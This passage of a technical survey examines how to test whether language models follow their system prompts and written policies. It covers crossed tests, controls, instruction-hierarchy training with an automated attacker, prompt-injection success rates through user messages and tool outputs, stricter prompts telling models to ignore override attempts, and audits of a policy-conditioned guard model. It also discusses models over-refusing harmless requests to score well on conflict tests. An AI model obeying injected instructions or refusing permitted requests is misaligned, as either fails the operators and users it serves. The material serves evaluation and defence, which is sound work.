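| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Violation | Compliant |
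| Rule B | Compliant | Violation |

To build a set like this, the tester writes a rule with a different limit for each of two categories, then swaps the limits to make the second rule. The two cases differ only in their category and share a number between the limits. The two rules contain the same words and figures, so neither sounds stricter. As with the data-retention rules in the first section, the model has to combine the rule with the case. Sadhu and colleagues made 200 sets from templates and calculated the answers by comparing numbers. They checked 45 sets by hand and found four with small language errors and none built incorrectly.

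If a model guesses each of the four answers independently, it has a (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.25%, chance of getting all four right. In 200 sets, that would happen 12 or 13 times on average, and 20 or more would be unusual. A model that ignores the rule and always gives the same answer to a case gets half of the individual answers right but never all four in a set. The same is true of a model that reads only the rule.

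Requiring all four answers to be right is strict, since a model that gets 90% of individual answers right, with its errors spread at random, gets all four right in only 66% of sets (0.9⁴). Reporting scores for pairs as well is helpful. *NaturalBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark with two images and two questions in each set, counts how often a model answers one question correctly for both images, how often it answers both questions correctly for one image, and how often it gets all four right. Comparing the first two scores can reveal which input the model neglects.

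A crossed test is needed only when the effect of the conditioning depends on the input, as it does with most written rules. A system prompt that asks for replies in French doesn't need one, because the right language is the same for every question and the model can correctly choose it from the system prompt alone.

### Controls

Even a carefully built test can contain shortcuts, which a tester can look for by training a simple classifier on only part of each item. Sadhu and colleagues did this for existing benchmarks with a word-counting classifier. On DynaBench, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 from the conversations alone when they trained it on part of the test set. On SafePyramid, it scored exactly 0.500 from the conversations alone but more than 0.90 from the rules alone. Checking only the conversations would have missed the shortcut in SafePyramid's rules, so a tester should run both checks.

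A language model can find shortcuts that word counts miss. *NaturalBench* reports training GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers, but not the images, from half of each of six popular image benchmarks. On the other halves, GPT-3.5 did much better than chance, and sometimes as well as a model trained with the images. On NaturalBench itself, it did no better than chance.

A test that finds no effect also needs a condition that must change the result, to show that the test can detect an effect. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rules from a set of compliance cases, the AUROC of their own detector stayed at about 0.95. When they deleted the cases and left the rules, it fell to 0.56, so the test could detect a loss of important information. They also checked that a model could solve the crossed test at all. Llama-3.1-8B, asked to reason step by step, got about three quarters of a sample of 40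 sets completely right. Without a result like that, low scores might only mean that the arithmetic or wording was too difficult.

The third control replaces the conditioning with irrelevant text of the same length. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires the real information to beat both the prompt without it and a placebo with the same form but no relevant content. If it beats only the first, the form of the prompt may explain the improvement. İşcan gave small programming models details of their failed attempts and let them try again. They solved 10 of 40 hard tasks with the details and 12 with the placebo, so there was no reason to credit the details with any success.

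The replacement text can itself affect the score. *PsyAgent* (2026) describes a test that replaced the correct character profiles with mismatched ones. The average prompt length was almost identical, at 513.92 and 514.27 tokens, but a mismatched profile may contradict the rest of the prompt, which could lower the score by itself. Neutral text avoids this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with a neutral phrase, repeated until the word count matches. Models process tokens, so it's better to match the number of tokens where possible.

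Blank space is a poor substitute for neutral sentences as padding. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used blank space and attributed the resulting loss of accuracy to length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compares several kinds of padding on a general-knowledge exam. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% when that text was masked so that the model could not attend to it, and 36.0% with blank space. At least for this model, the type of padding mattered far more than the length.

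### Comparing open-ended answers

Flip rates require a definite right answer. Sometimes the tester can create one by checking a single property, such as whether a reply is in French or refuses the request. For a change that is harder to define, such as a warmer tone, the tester can compare several whole responses under each conditioning, since responses usually differ even when the prompt and conditioning stay the same.

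Rauba and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Sample k responses under the original conditioning and k under the new one.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the similarity between pairs of embeddings.
3. Compare the similarities among the original responses with the similarities between original and new responses. The difference between these two distributions is the effect size.
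4. Shuffle all 2k responses, divide them into two groups at random and calculate the difference again. Repeat this B times.

The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B), where B is the total number of shuffles. It estimates how often a difference at least that large would arise if the conditioning had no effect. The shuffling reuses existing responses, so it requires no further calls to the model.

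One study instructed models to act in a particular role, then asked them a medical question. None of the four medical roles significantly changed GPT-4's answers. Acting as a comedian (p < 0.001) or a conference reviewer (p < 0.01) did, but acting as a child or a robot from the future did not. These results do not prove that GPT-4 ignored the child and robot roles, since the sample may have been too small or the similarity measure may have missed the change.

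Testing many roles also makes false alarms more likely. The simplest correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For eight roles, 0.05 becomes 0.00625. Reaching that threshold takes at least 159 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(1 + B). *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) gives code for a similar test that doesn't add 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value. That code can return a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random shuffles can justify.

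With enough samples, almost any change to a prompt becomes statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. A trivial rewording raised the share of "yes" answers from 87.0% to 94.8%, and with 168,700 responses to each version the p-value was practically zero. They therefore collect several rewordings that should make no difference, estimate the share of "yes" answers for each, and measure how far the new prompt's share is from the nearest of these. The new prompt counts as different only if that distance exceeds a threshold. The rewordings share a fixed number of responses, so using too many makes each estimate noisy. The method was worked out only for yes-or-no answers, but the principle applies more widely, so a new system prompt should change the output more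 than a paraphrase of the old one does.

Embedding similarity can also reflect text length rather than meaning. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with one embedding model and from 0.452 to 0.612 with another. With a third, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. If a new system prompt makes replies longer, a similarity test might show a change in meaning that did not occur. As a check, Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated the analysis. This reproduced 81% of an effect that one of them had previously reported as a change in political discussion. The same check works for model responses and needs no new embeddings.

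None of these tests shows whether a change was the right one. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the responses or score them against the original list of expected changes.

### Measuring changes in probability

Some models provide the probability of each token. The tester can then choose a response y that the conditioning calls for and measure how much more probable the conditioning makes it:

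D = [ln p(y|x,c) − ln p(y|x, no c)] / n

Here n is the number of tokens in y, and "no c" means the model runs without any conditioning. (In the first section, p(y|x) was instead an average over possible conditionings.) *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to measure how a context affects the probability of a given response. If D is 0.05 nats per token and the response has 40 tokens, the total difference is 2 nats, so the conditioning makes the response e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

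Averaging over tokens can hide where the difference comes from, since the first few words may account for most of it, as with the French replies in the previous section. Also reporting the total, or the difference for the first few tokens, avoids this. The formula has the same weakness as an ablation test, because removing c changes the length and format of the prompt. Comparing two conditionings, with ln p(y|x,c₁) − ln p(y|x,c₂), is usually better.

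The persuasion score described earlier measures the size of a change in probabilities but not its direction. If a model is equally likely to block or allow a request, moving to 80% "block" and moving to 80% "allow" both give a score of 0.19 nats. Du and colleagues checked whether contexts that persuaded the model to give the answer they supported scored higher than contexts that did not. The difference was significant in 59% of cases for open questions and only 34% for yes-or-no questions. A high persuasion score is therefore weak evidence that a model did what the context required.

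Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, proposed a score for how far the context moves a model's answers towards a target. The score is the distance between the answers and the target without the context, minus the distance with it. In the simplest version, this is the change in the probability of the target answer. If a new rule requires "allow" and the probability of "allow" rises from 10% to 40%, the score is 0.30. The flip rate would not count this change, since "block" is still the more likely answer. Another version gives partial credit for answers close to the target, so if the target rating for a film is 9, a shift towards 7 counts for more than a shift towards 3.

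This sensitivity helps a developer tell whether a repair is starting to work. But for a deployed guard model that always gives its most likely answer, a rise from 10% to 40% makes no practical difference.

### Choosing a test

The best choice depends on how many responses the tester can afford and whether the model provides probabilities. The costs below are examples.

| Situation | Test | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
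|---|---|---|---|
| Text output and a very small budget | Swap test with 30 pairs | 60 responses | The model may only notice how permissive a rule sounds |
| Text output and definite right answers | Crossed test with 200 sets | 800 responses, plus controls | The rules may be artificial |
| Text output and open-ended answers | Shuffling test with 30 inputs, two conditionings and 20 responses to each | 1,200 responses | It detects a change but not whether the change is right |
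| Token probabilities available | Change in the probability of the required answer | Two calculations per comparison | The change may be too small to affect the output |
| Ability to train models | Training without the conditioning | A full training run | It reveals more about the data than about the finished model |

Thirty pairs are enough to identify a model that almost never responds to its conditioning. If the model makes no correct flips, its true flip rate is probably below about 10%. Comparing two moderately good models takes more pairs, because with only 30, a flip rate of 36% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

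Probabilities are easy to use when the answer is one word or a short phrase. They are less convenient for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. For such a model, sampling several complete responses and calculating the flip rate is usually simpler.

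## System prompts

A system prompt can fail because a user's instruction overrides it or because its influence fades as the conversation gets longer. Both causes may produce the same symptom. If an assistant told to write in English answers in French at the tenth message, the user may have asked for French, the earlier messages may have weakened the system prompt, or both may have happened, as in Kariyappa and Suh's test of Gemma. A tester can isolate the conflict by having the user contradict the system prompt in the first message. Isolating the fading requires a long conversation in which the user never contradicts the system prompt.

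### When a user contradicts the system prompt

Geng and colleagues built an easily copied test from 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of contradictory rules. The pairs covered language (English or French), capitalisation, word count, number of sentences, whether to use certain keywords, and how often a word should appear. For every task and pair, they put one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 cases. They chose rules that models could usually follow when there was no conflict, so a failure in a conflict would not just mean that the rule was too hard.

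A program then sorted the replies by whether they followed the system prompt, the user or neither. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 12% of its replies. Of those replies, 47.9% followed the system prompt, 0.7% followed the user and 51.4% followed neither. Users almost never overrode the system prompt in these replies, but someone who recorded only the 47.9% might conclude that they often did, so "neither" is worth counting separately.

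Testing both directions matters because models favour some outputs by default. When both rules were in the user's message and neither had priority, all six models tended towards lower case and towards longer replies of ten or more sentences. A model that always writes in lower case will comply with the system prompt in half of the capitalisation cases without using it, but it will score zero if the two directions are scored as a pair, as in a swap test.

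Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to short prompts raised GPT-4o's obedience from 47.0% to 63.8%, but adding it to longer, more realistic prompts raised it only from 35.8% to 40.7%. Numbering the two conflicting instructions and stating which took priority raised Llama-3.1-70B's obedience from 14.2% to 75.8%, so the model could apply a priority when the prompt stated it explicitly. Few developers can use this fix, though, because they would have to label the user's contradictory instruction before the user has written it.

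Unlike a user's message, a system prompt comes first, has a special role marker, and usually reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these features separately in 14 open-weight models while keeping the text of the instructions the same. When two contradictory instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first. Putting the instructions in separate messages cut that share by 20 to 61 percentage points. A tester who puts both instructions in one message may therefore get the opposite result from one who separates them.

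The system role did surprisingly little to make models follow an instruction. In all 24 configurations of the Qwen models, when an instruction in the system message at the start of the conversation conflicted with later lines, the model usually didn't follow it. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-14B followed the system message in 6% of conflicts and Qwen3.5-27B in 41.5%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank instructions by role, followed it in most conflicts. But when the task was to choose a tool or a place to save a file, every model, including gpt-oss, followed the instruction less often in the system message than in a user message labelled as the operator's policy.

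### How newer models score

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. The system prompt set a rule, and the user tried to get the model to break it, for example by saying a forbidden word. On average, the models followed the rule in 84.6% of cases. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B.

Some of the improvement since Geng and colleagues' test probably reflects better models, but the two tests also measure different things. In the later test, a refusal satisfies a ban on saying a word. In the earlier one, it would have counted as following neither rule. The models handled 96.6% of requests correctly when there was no conflict, so their high scores don't come from refusing everything. They were much worse at obeying a ban on all tool calls (53.2%) than a ban on one particular tool (89.5%), so a model with a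 high average can still be weak at something a given product needs.

McCauley and colleagues also compared a plain statement of each rule with a stricter version that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule and prohibited workarounds such as encoding the answer. The table shows how often the models followed each version.

| Model | Plain rule | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% |
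| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of 32 configurations | 78.3% | 93.2% |

This is about the easiest fix available, so developers should try it first. Also prescribing the exact wording of the refusal lowered the average score to 85.0% and DeepSeek V3.1's score to 41.1%. That version required models to both follow the rule and give the scripted refusal, so the lower score does not show that they broke the original rule more often. Scoring the two requirements separately would show whether they did.

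TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker wrote as user messages. The rate was 3.77% when the attack was hidden in material from a tool, such as an email or a webpage. McCauley and colleagues found a similar gap in some models. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt 92.7% of the time when users' instructions conflicted with it, but resisted instructions in tool outputs only 61.2% of the time. A good score against users is therefore not enough for an agent that reads outside material.

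### Training models to rank instructions

Some of this progress comes from training models to handle conflicting instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that language models were vulnerable to attack largely because they often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users and third parties. They proposed an explicit ranking of instructions and a way to generate data for training models to follow it.

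*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking precisely. The model starts with all possible replies and considers instructions from the system, developer, user and tools, in that order. If any remaining replies satisfy an instruction, the model keeps only those. Otherwise, it ignores the instruction. For example, if the system prompt requires valid JSON and the user asks for French, the reply should be JSON containing French text. If the user asks for plain prose instead, the model should ignore that request.

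They trained GPT-5-Mini on this ranking with reinforcement learning. Each exercise had a simple system rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checked whether the reply obeyed it. A second language model wrote user messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It could test several messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise them, so the exercises got harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. The rules were kept simple so that low rewards would reflect trouble handling the conflict between the rule and the user's message, rather than trouble with the task itself.

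After training, average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's conversations where system and user instructions conflicted, the score rose from 84% to 95%, but it stayed at 86% where system and developer instructions conflicted. Paid testers who could keep refining their attacks succeeded in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% before training. Some general qualities got slightly worse. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

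A model can also do well on conflict tests by refusing too much. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden in the training, such as a request for a password that the system prompt said was not secret. When they left these out, robustness rose further, to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Conflict tests alone would have made this worse model look better, so any test of a system prompt should include allowed requests that resemble violations.

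The variety of the training examples probably matters too. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four of their six kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two, where the gains were inconsistent. One way to get more variety is to pair two text-processing instructions and run a program for each to produce the responses, as *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes. The programs produce exact examples of what each instruction requires, so no person or language model has to write them.

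### When the system prompt fades

In the measurements by Xiang described in the first section, training made the effect of a prompt fade faster. The difference that two prompts leave in a model's internal states is roughly proportional to t^(−α) after t tokens of identical text, so a larger α means faster fading. Beyond the first layers, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models with the same architecture. If the text grows from 16 to 1,024 tokens, an α of 0.6 leaves about 8% of the difference at 16 tokens, and an α of 0.35 leaves 23%.

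The rate at which the difference between prompts shrank hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In the second-to-last layer of the trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, α was 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word and 0.70 for completely unrelated sentences, even though the unrelated sentences produced a larger initial difference.

The simplest explanation is dilution. If a model attends equally to a prompt of P tokens and the t tokens that follow it, the prompt receives P/(P + t) of the attention. A 100-token prompt would therefore receive half the attention after 100 more tokens and 9% after 1,000. The prompt can also act indirectly, through later tokens that absorb information from it and pass it on. Xiang calls this "relay".

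Xiang proved that, for a fixed prompt and continuation, the difference in the final layer cannot exceed

C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model's weights. Dilution gives the 1/t, and each layer after the first can add a logarithmic factor through relay. The proof assumes that attention scores have a limit and that the activations entering the normalisation layers never get too close to zero. Xiang checked the second assumption on sample texts but did not prove it for all texts.

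The bound implies that the prompt's direct effect on the next token eventually vanishes if the intervening text is the same. But it barely constrains that effect in conversations of realistic length. For a 12-layer model and 1,000 tokens, (12 + ln 1000)^11 / 1000 is about 10^11, before multiplying by P and C. C is also enormous in trained models, because it grows exponentially with the spread of their attention scores. Beyond the first layer, the measured exponents are below 1, which neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem.

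To trace how the prompt influenced later output, Xiang split the output of each attention layer into a direct part, from reading the prompt, and a relayed part, from reading later tokens. In the untrained Pythia-160M, the relayed part accounted for 73% to 97% of the late difference in every layer after the first, and it barely decayed. The relayed part began to lose information within roughly the first billion tokens of training, when forgetting also sped up. By the end of training, the two parts partly cancelled each other out. In the deeper layers, they decayed with exponents of about 0.4 and 0.2, but their sum decayed faster, with an exponent of about 0.6, so neither part alone gives the rate of forgetting.

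Attention weights are a poor measure of how much a model uses its system prompt. A chart of attention to the prompt misses information that the model reads indirectly, from later tokens that already carry it. Trained models also give a lot of attention to the first token and to punctuation, whatever the prompt contains. A model can therefore appear to attend closely to its system prompt while using little of what distinguishes that prompt from others.

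### Testing for fading in a conversation

Xiang let models continue freely from different prompts, then trained a simple classifier to guess the prompt from a short window of the output, to test how much information about the prompt remained. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could no longer detect differences in detail, wording or genre.

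This suggests that some instructions are more likely to fade than others. If the system prompt tells the model to write in French, its earlier French replies also show it what to do. A ban on investment advice doesn't affect replies about mortgages, so if the user later asks about shares, the model has only the system prompt to rely on. A test of fading should include a few rules that apply only late in the conversation, with the same questions asked at the start for comparison.

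The tester can also run a swap test late in the conversation by keeping the transcript, replacing the system prompt and generating the next reply. If the reply does not change as it should, any earlier compliance may have come from the transcript instead of the system prompt. The earlier replies should be compatible with both prompts, since otherwise the swap itself creates a conflict between the prompt and the transcript.

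Xiang ran 32 eight-turn conversations in which the system prompt told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, while the user asked in English for successive chapters of a story. The model replied in French 90% of the time in the first turn and 81% to 87% of the time in later turns. It stayed in French throughout 78% of the conversations, but with so few conversations, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 61% to 89%.

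### Contrasting predictions with and without the prompt

If the system prompt still has some effect, a developer can amplify it without retraining the model. The model predicts the next token y twice, once with the system prompt c and once without it. In both cases x contains the rest of the conversation, including the reply so far. The developer then gives each token the score

ln p(y|x,c) + (w − 1) × [ln p(y|x,c) − ln p(y|x, no c)]

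and converts the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1. The part in square brackets is the change in log probability that the previous section used to measure the effect of conditioning. Setting w = 1 leaves the model as it was, and a larger w exaggerates whatever the system prompt changed.

Suppose the system prompt asks for French, the user asks a question in English, and the reply can begin with "Oui" or "Yes".

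| First word | Without the prompt | With the prompt | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oui | 5% | 40% | 70% | 89% |
| Yes | 95% | 60% | 30% | 11% |

The prompt greatly increased the probability of "Oui", but not enough to make it the more likely word. Doubling the prompt's effect on the log odds makes "Oui" more likely than the alternative.

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced this method for image generators in 2022 and called it classifier-free guidance. Earlier systems used a separate classifier to push an image towards the requested category. Ho and Salimans instead trained one model that sometimes received the category and sometimes did not, then contrasted its two predictions. In 2023, Guillaume Sanchez and colleagues applied the method to the prompts of language models. That year, Weijia Shi and colleagues used the same contrast to make models rely on a supplied document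 over memorised facts, and called it context-aware decoding. Ordinary language models need no special training for this, because a developer can get the second prediction by leaving out the prompt.

Guidance cannot help a fully context-blind model, since the term in brackets is zero for every token. It also amplifies accidental effects of the prompt. Suppose a stray word has a probability of 0.1% with the prompt and 0.0001% without it. At w = 2, its probability would rise to about 22% in the example above. Restricting the choice to words that are fairly likely with the prompt prevents this. If fading had reduced the prompt's effect on the log odds to a quarter of its original size, setting w = 4 would restore it, but would amplify the accidental effects just as much. Making the second prediction also roughly doubles the computation.

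### Increasing attention to the prompt

Dilution reduces the attention that the prompt receives, so Xiang tried to restore some of it by adding s × ln((q + 1)/P) to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. Here q is the current position in the text, P is the length of the prompt and s sets the strength. With s = 0.5, a 20-token prompt and a position around 2,000, each prompt token gets about ten times as much weight before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1.

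In Pythia-160M, this boost reduced α in the second-to-last layer from 0.65 to 0.48 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.6%. As a control, Xiang boosted an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, which reduced α only to 0.63. This is good evidence that the prompt faded because it was losing attention, at least in this small model.

The boost also made models follow their instructions more often. When the system prompt asked for French and outputs were 2,048 tokens long, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In the 1.5B version, it rose from 84% to 94–100%, depending on the boost. But the share of the 1.5B model's outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half also rose, from 19% to 56–69%. This side effect may be smaller in normal use, because the test forced the model to keep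 writing after its story had ended, and much of that extra text was filler.

In the eight-turn conversations, weaker boosts raised the share that stayed in French from 78% to between 84% and 91%. The model talked about the instruction more than usual in its first reply, but not in later turns. These differences are too small to be reliable with 32 conversations. A constant boost worked about as well as one that grew with the text, so a developer can use the constant one, which is simpler.

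### Steering the hierarchy while the model runs

Boosting the system prompt does not necessarily stop a contradictory user message from winning. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, therefore strengthened one instruction and weakened the other. Their method, V-Steer, changes the value vectors, which hold the information that an attention head collects from each token. It works as follows:

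1. Run the model once on the whole prompt and find its most likely first token.
2. For each attention head, calculate how much the system instruction and the user's contradictory instruction each contribute to that token's score.
3. In the heads where the user's instruction contributes more, multiply the value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.
4. Generate the reply with the changed values.

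On Geng and colleagues' test, V-Steer raised obedience to the system prompt from between 4% and 18% to between 70% and 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the attention weights instead resulted in 58% to 79% obedience and made generation 2.4 times slower, whereas V-Steer added about 1% to generation time. Zeng and colleagues also used a broader benchmark to compare V-Steer with a model trained on conflicts. On three of four models, V-Steer combined with a prompt that stated the ranking did slightly better than training, but it did worse on the smallest Qwen model.

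These results are for older open models. V-Steer needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot be used on commercial models through an API. It also requires the conflicting pieces of text to be identified. A simpler version treats the entire system prompt as one instruction and the entire user message as the other, but the user message usually contains the task. This version cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weakening the user message by only a quarter kept the score at 64.2% and still raised obedience from 6.8% to 60.6%. When the system prompt and the user agreed, the standard version of V-Steer lowered the average score by 2 points and the scores on two safety tasks by about 8.

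Shifting a model's activations along a single direction can also change whether it follows the system prompt or the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user when the two conflicted, although a simple classifier could predict from its activations which one it would follow. Pushing the activations towards the system prompt's side raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Directions chosen mainly for separating the two outcomes well did not give comparable control. This experiment covered only four kinds of conflict in one model. Of the eight models in the wider study, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others it made no difference which message contained the instruction. A developer should therefore measure a model's existing preference before trying to correct it.

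## Guard models and judges given a written policy

Some guard models, such as Llama Guard 3, learned a fixed list of harm categories in training, so changing what they block requires retraining them. Others receive their rules in the prompt each time they run, so a company can change what they block by editing a text file. The prompt also contains general instructions, the conversation to check and the required answer format. The guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and may also name the rule that the conversation broke.

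Giving a guard model a list of rules works only if its verdict depends on that list. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard of this kind, which must enforce any newly added rule and may label a danger "safe" if no active rule covers it. Labeling a danger "safe" is difficult for a model trained to treat dangerous things as unsafe.

### Why a general sense of harm can replace the rules

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety judgment into two steps. The judge first works out what a message is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that description. Safety training links the description directly to a verdict, so a judge can reach a verdict without using the policy.

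They treat this as a Bayesian update, in which the judge starts with a belief from training and the policy is evidence that may change it. Suppose training has made a judge 99% sure that a message is unsafe, and the policy counts as 20 to 1 evidence that it is safe. The odds of "unsafe" fall from 99:1 to 99:20, so the judge is still 83% sure that the message is unsafe. Given the same policy, a judge with no prior opinion would be 95% sure that the message is safe. These invented numbers illustrate how a guard could obey a rule about emojis, on which it has no strong prior belief, and disregard one about weapons, on which it does.

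Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models trained specifically for safety. The judges were generally unlikely to follow a definition of safety that departed from their training. They could, however, apply new facts given in the prompt. When the researchers explained recent slang and events in a set of 194 prompts, the average F1 score rose by 0.06, or about 10%. An earlier study cited in the paper found that some of the four judges it tested did adapt when a strict definition became lenient.

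They also predicted that judges that answer with neutral labels, such as 1 and 2, would be easier to steer, because training hasn't tied those labels to a verdict. A developer can try such labels without retraining the judge.

### Removing and reordering the rules

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published the rule-removal test described earlier, in which they deleted only the rule that a conversation broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". They also reordered the rules, which should not change the verdict. They ran these tests on Qwen3-4B, a general model, with and without written reasoning, and on DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply rules that its users supply.

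| Model | Verdict correctly turned safe after removal | Same verdict in every order | Accuracy in original order | Average accuracy in other orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard-8B was the most accurate of the three models when the rules were in their original order, but its accuracy fell the most when the order changed. Reordering the rules would not reduce the accuracy of a model that applied each rule separately.

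The 64% for Qwen3-4B is less impressive than it looks. Even with all the rules present, the model missed most violations, which gave it an F1 score of 26.9%, and a model that tends to answer "safe" will also tend to do so after a rule is removed. The other two rows are a fairer comparison because their F1 scores were close (55.1% with reasoning and 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B). Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training weakened the ability to reason about rules. That may be right, but they compared different models of different sizes, so they did not measure what DynaGuard's training changed.

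### How LPG works

Li and colleagues built Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) to get the benefit of reasoning without the delay. They first trained a teacher model to write its reasoning in three stages:

1. Work out what the user really wants, including any harmful aim hidden behind a role-play or hypothetical question.
2. Pick out the relevant rules and decide whether the conversation breaks them.
3. Give a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

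LPG replaces the first two stages with ten latent tokens, four for the user's intent and six for the rules. A latent token is a vector that the model feeds back into itself in place of a written word. LPG is trained to match the teacher's internal state at the start of the verdict, and removing this training objective lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. It is also trained to reconstruct a short summary of each stage from the latent tokens, so that the tokens carry information about the intent and the rules. LPG-4B took 0.75 seconds per case, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

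The training data contain 40,000 records from two collections with written rules, DynaBench and GuardSet-X, and from several general safety datasets. Li and colleagues rewrote the harm categories of the general datasets as rules. They also aimed never to show LPG the same list of rules twice, so that it could not rely on a rule's position or memorise its wording.

The rules can remain uninformative even when the list varies. The list always included the broken rule when the correct verdict was "unsafe". If harmful content nearly always comes with a rule against it, the rule is redundant conditioning, however often its position and the rules around it change. Removing that redundancy would require also pairing the same content with a list that allows it.

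LPG scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, compared with 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Li and colleagues also tested LPG on a harder version of DynaBench, in which they shuffled lists and removed the broken rule from some cases. LPG scored 72.2% on this version and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. The 0.4-point difference is within their margin of error for repeated runs, which is up to 1.3 points.

### The audit of LPG

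In August 2026, Sadhu and colleagues ran LPG on all 800 rows of their crossed test, giving it each rule through the channel its developers provide for custom policies. LPG reached an AUROC of 0.535, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It got all four answers right in 1% of sets, compared with the 6.25% expected from independent guesses.

The researchers then took 200 violations from the test and placed each broken rule in a list with four unrelated rules. LPG flagged 182 of the violations. The table shows the results when they changed the list.

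| Change to the list | Correct response | LPG's response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the broken rule | All verdicts turn safe | 44.5% turned safe |
| Remove every rule | All verdicts turn safe | 44.5% turned safe |
| Replace the broken rule with its permissive counterpart | All verdicts turn safe | 7.1% turned safe |
| Shuffle the list | No verdict changes | 92.5% stayed the same |
| Add more unrelated rules | No verdict changes | 2.7% turned safe |

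LPG was fairly stable when the list of rules changed in ways that should not matter, so random variation cannot explain its failures. Removing the violated rule had much more effect than replacing it with a permissive one. Perhaps LPG responds much more to whether the list contains a rule on the subject than to what that rule allows.

The 7.1% figure may also reflect the difficulty of the task. In the bank example from the testing section, LPG would have to match the account type to its limit and compare two numbers before changing its verdict. It may have processed the rule but failed at the comparison. The test that removes the rule requires no arithmetic, so its 44.5% result is clearer evidence that many of LPG's verdicts did not depend on the rule.

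LPG named the right rule 91–95% of the time, but this does not prove that it applied the rule. The other rules in the list came from unrelated fields, so LPG could pick the right one by subject alone, for example by matching a case about bank accounts to the only rule about banking. An auditor should therefore change the cited rule and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

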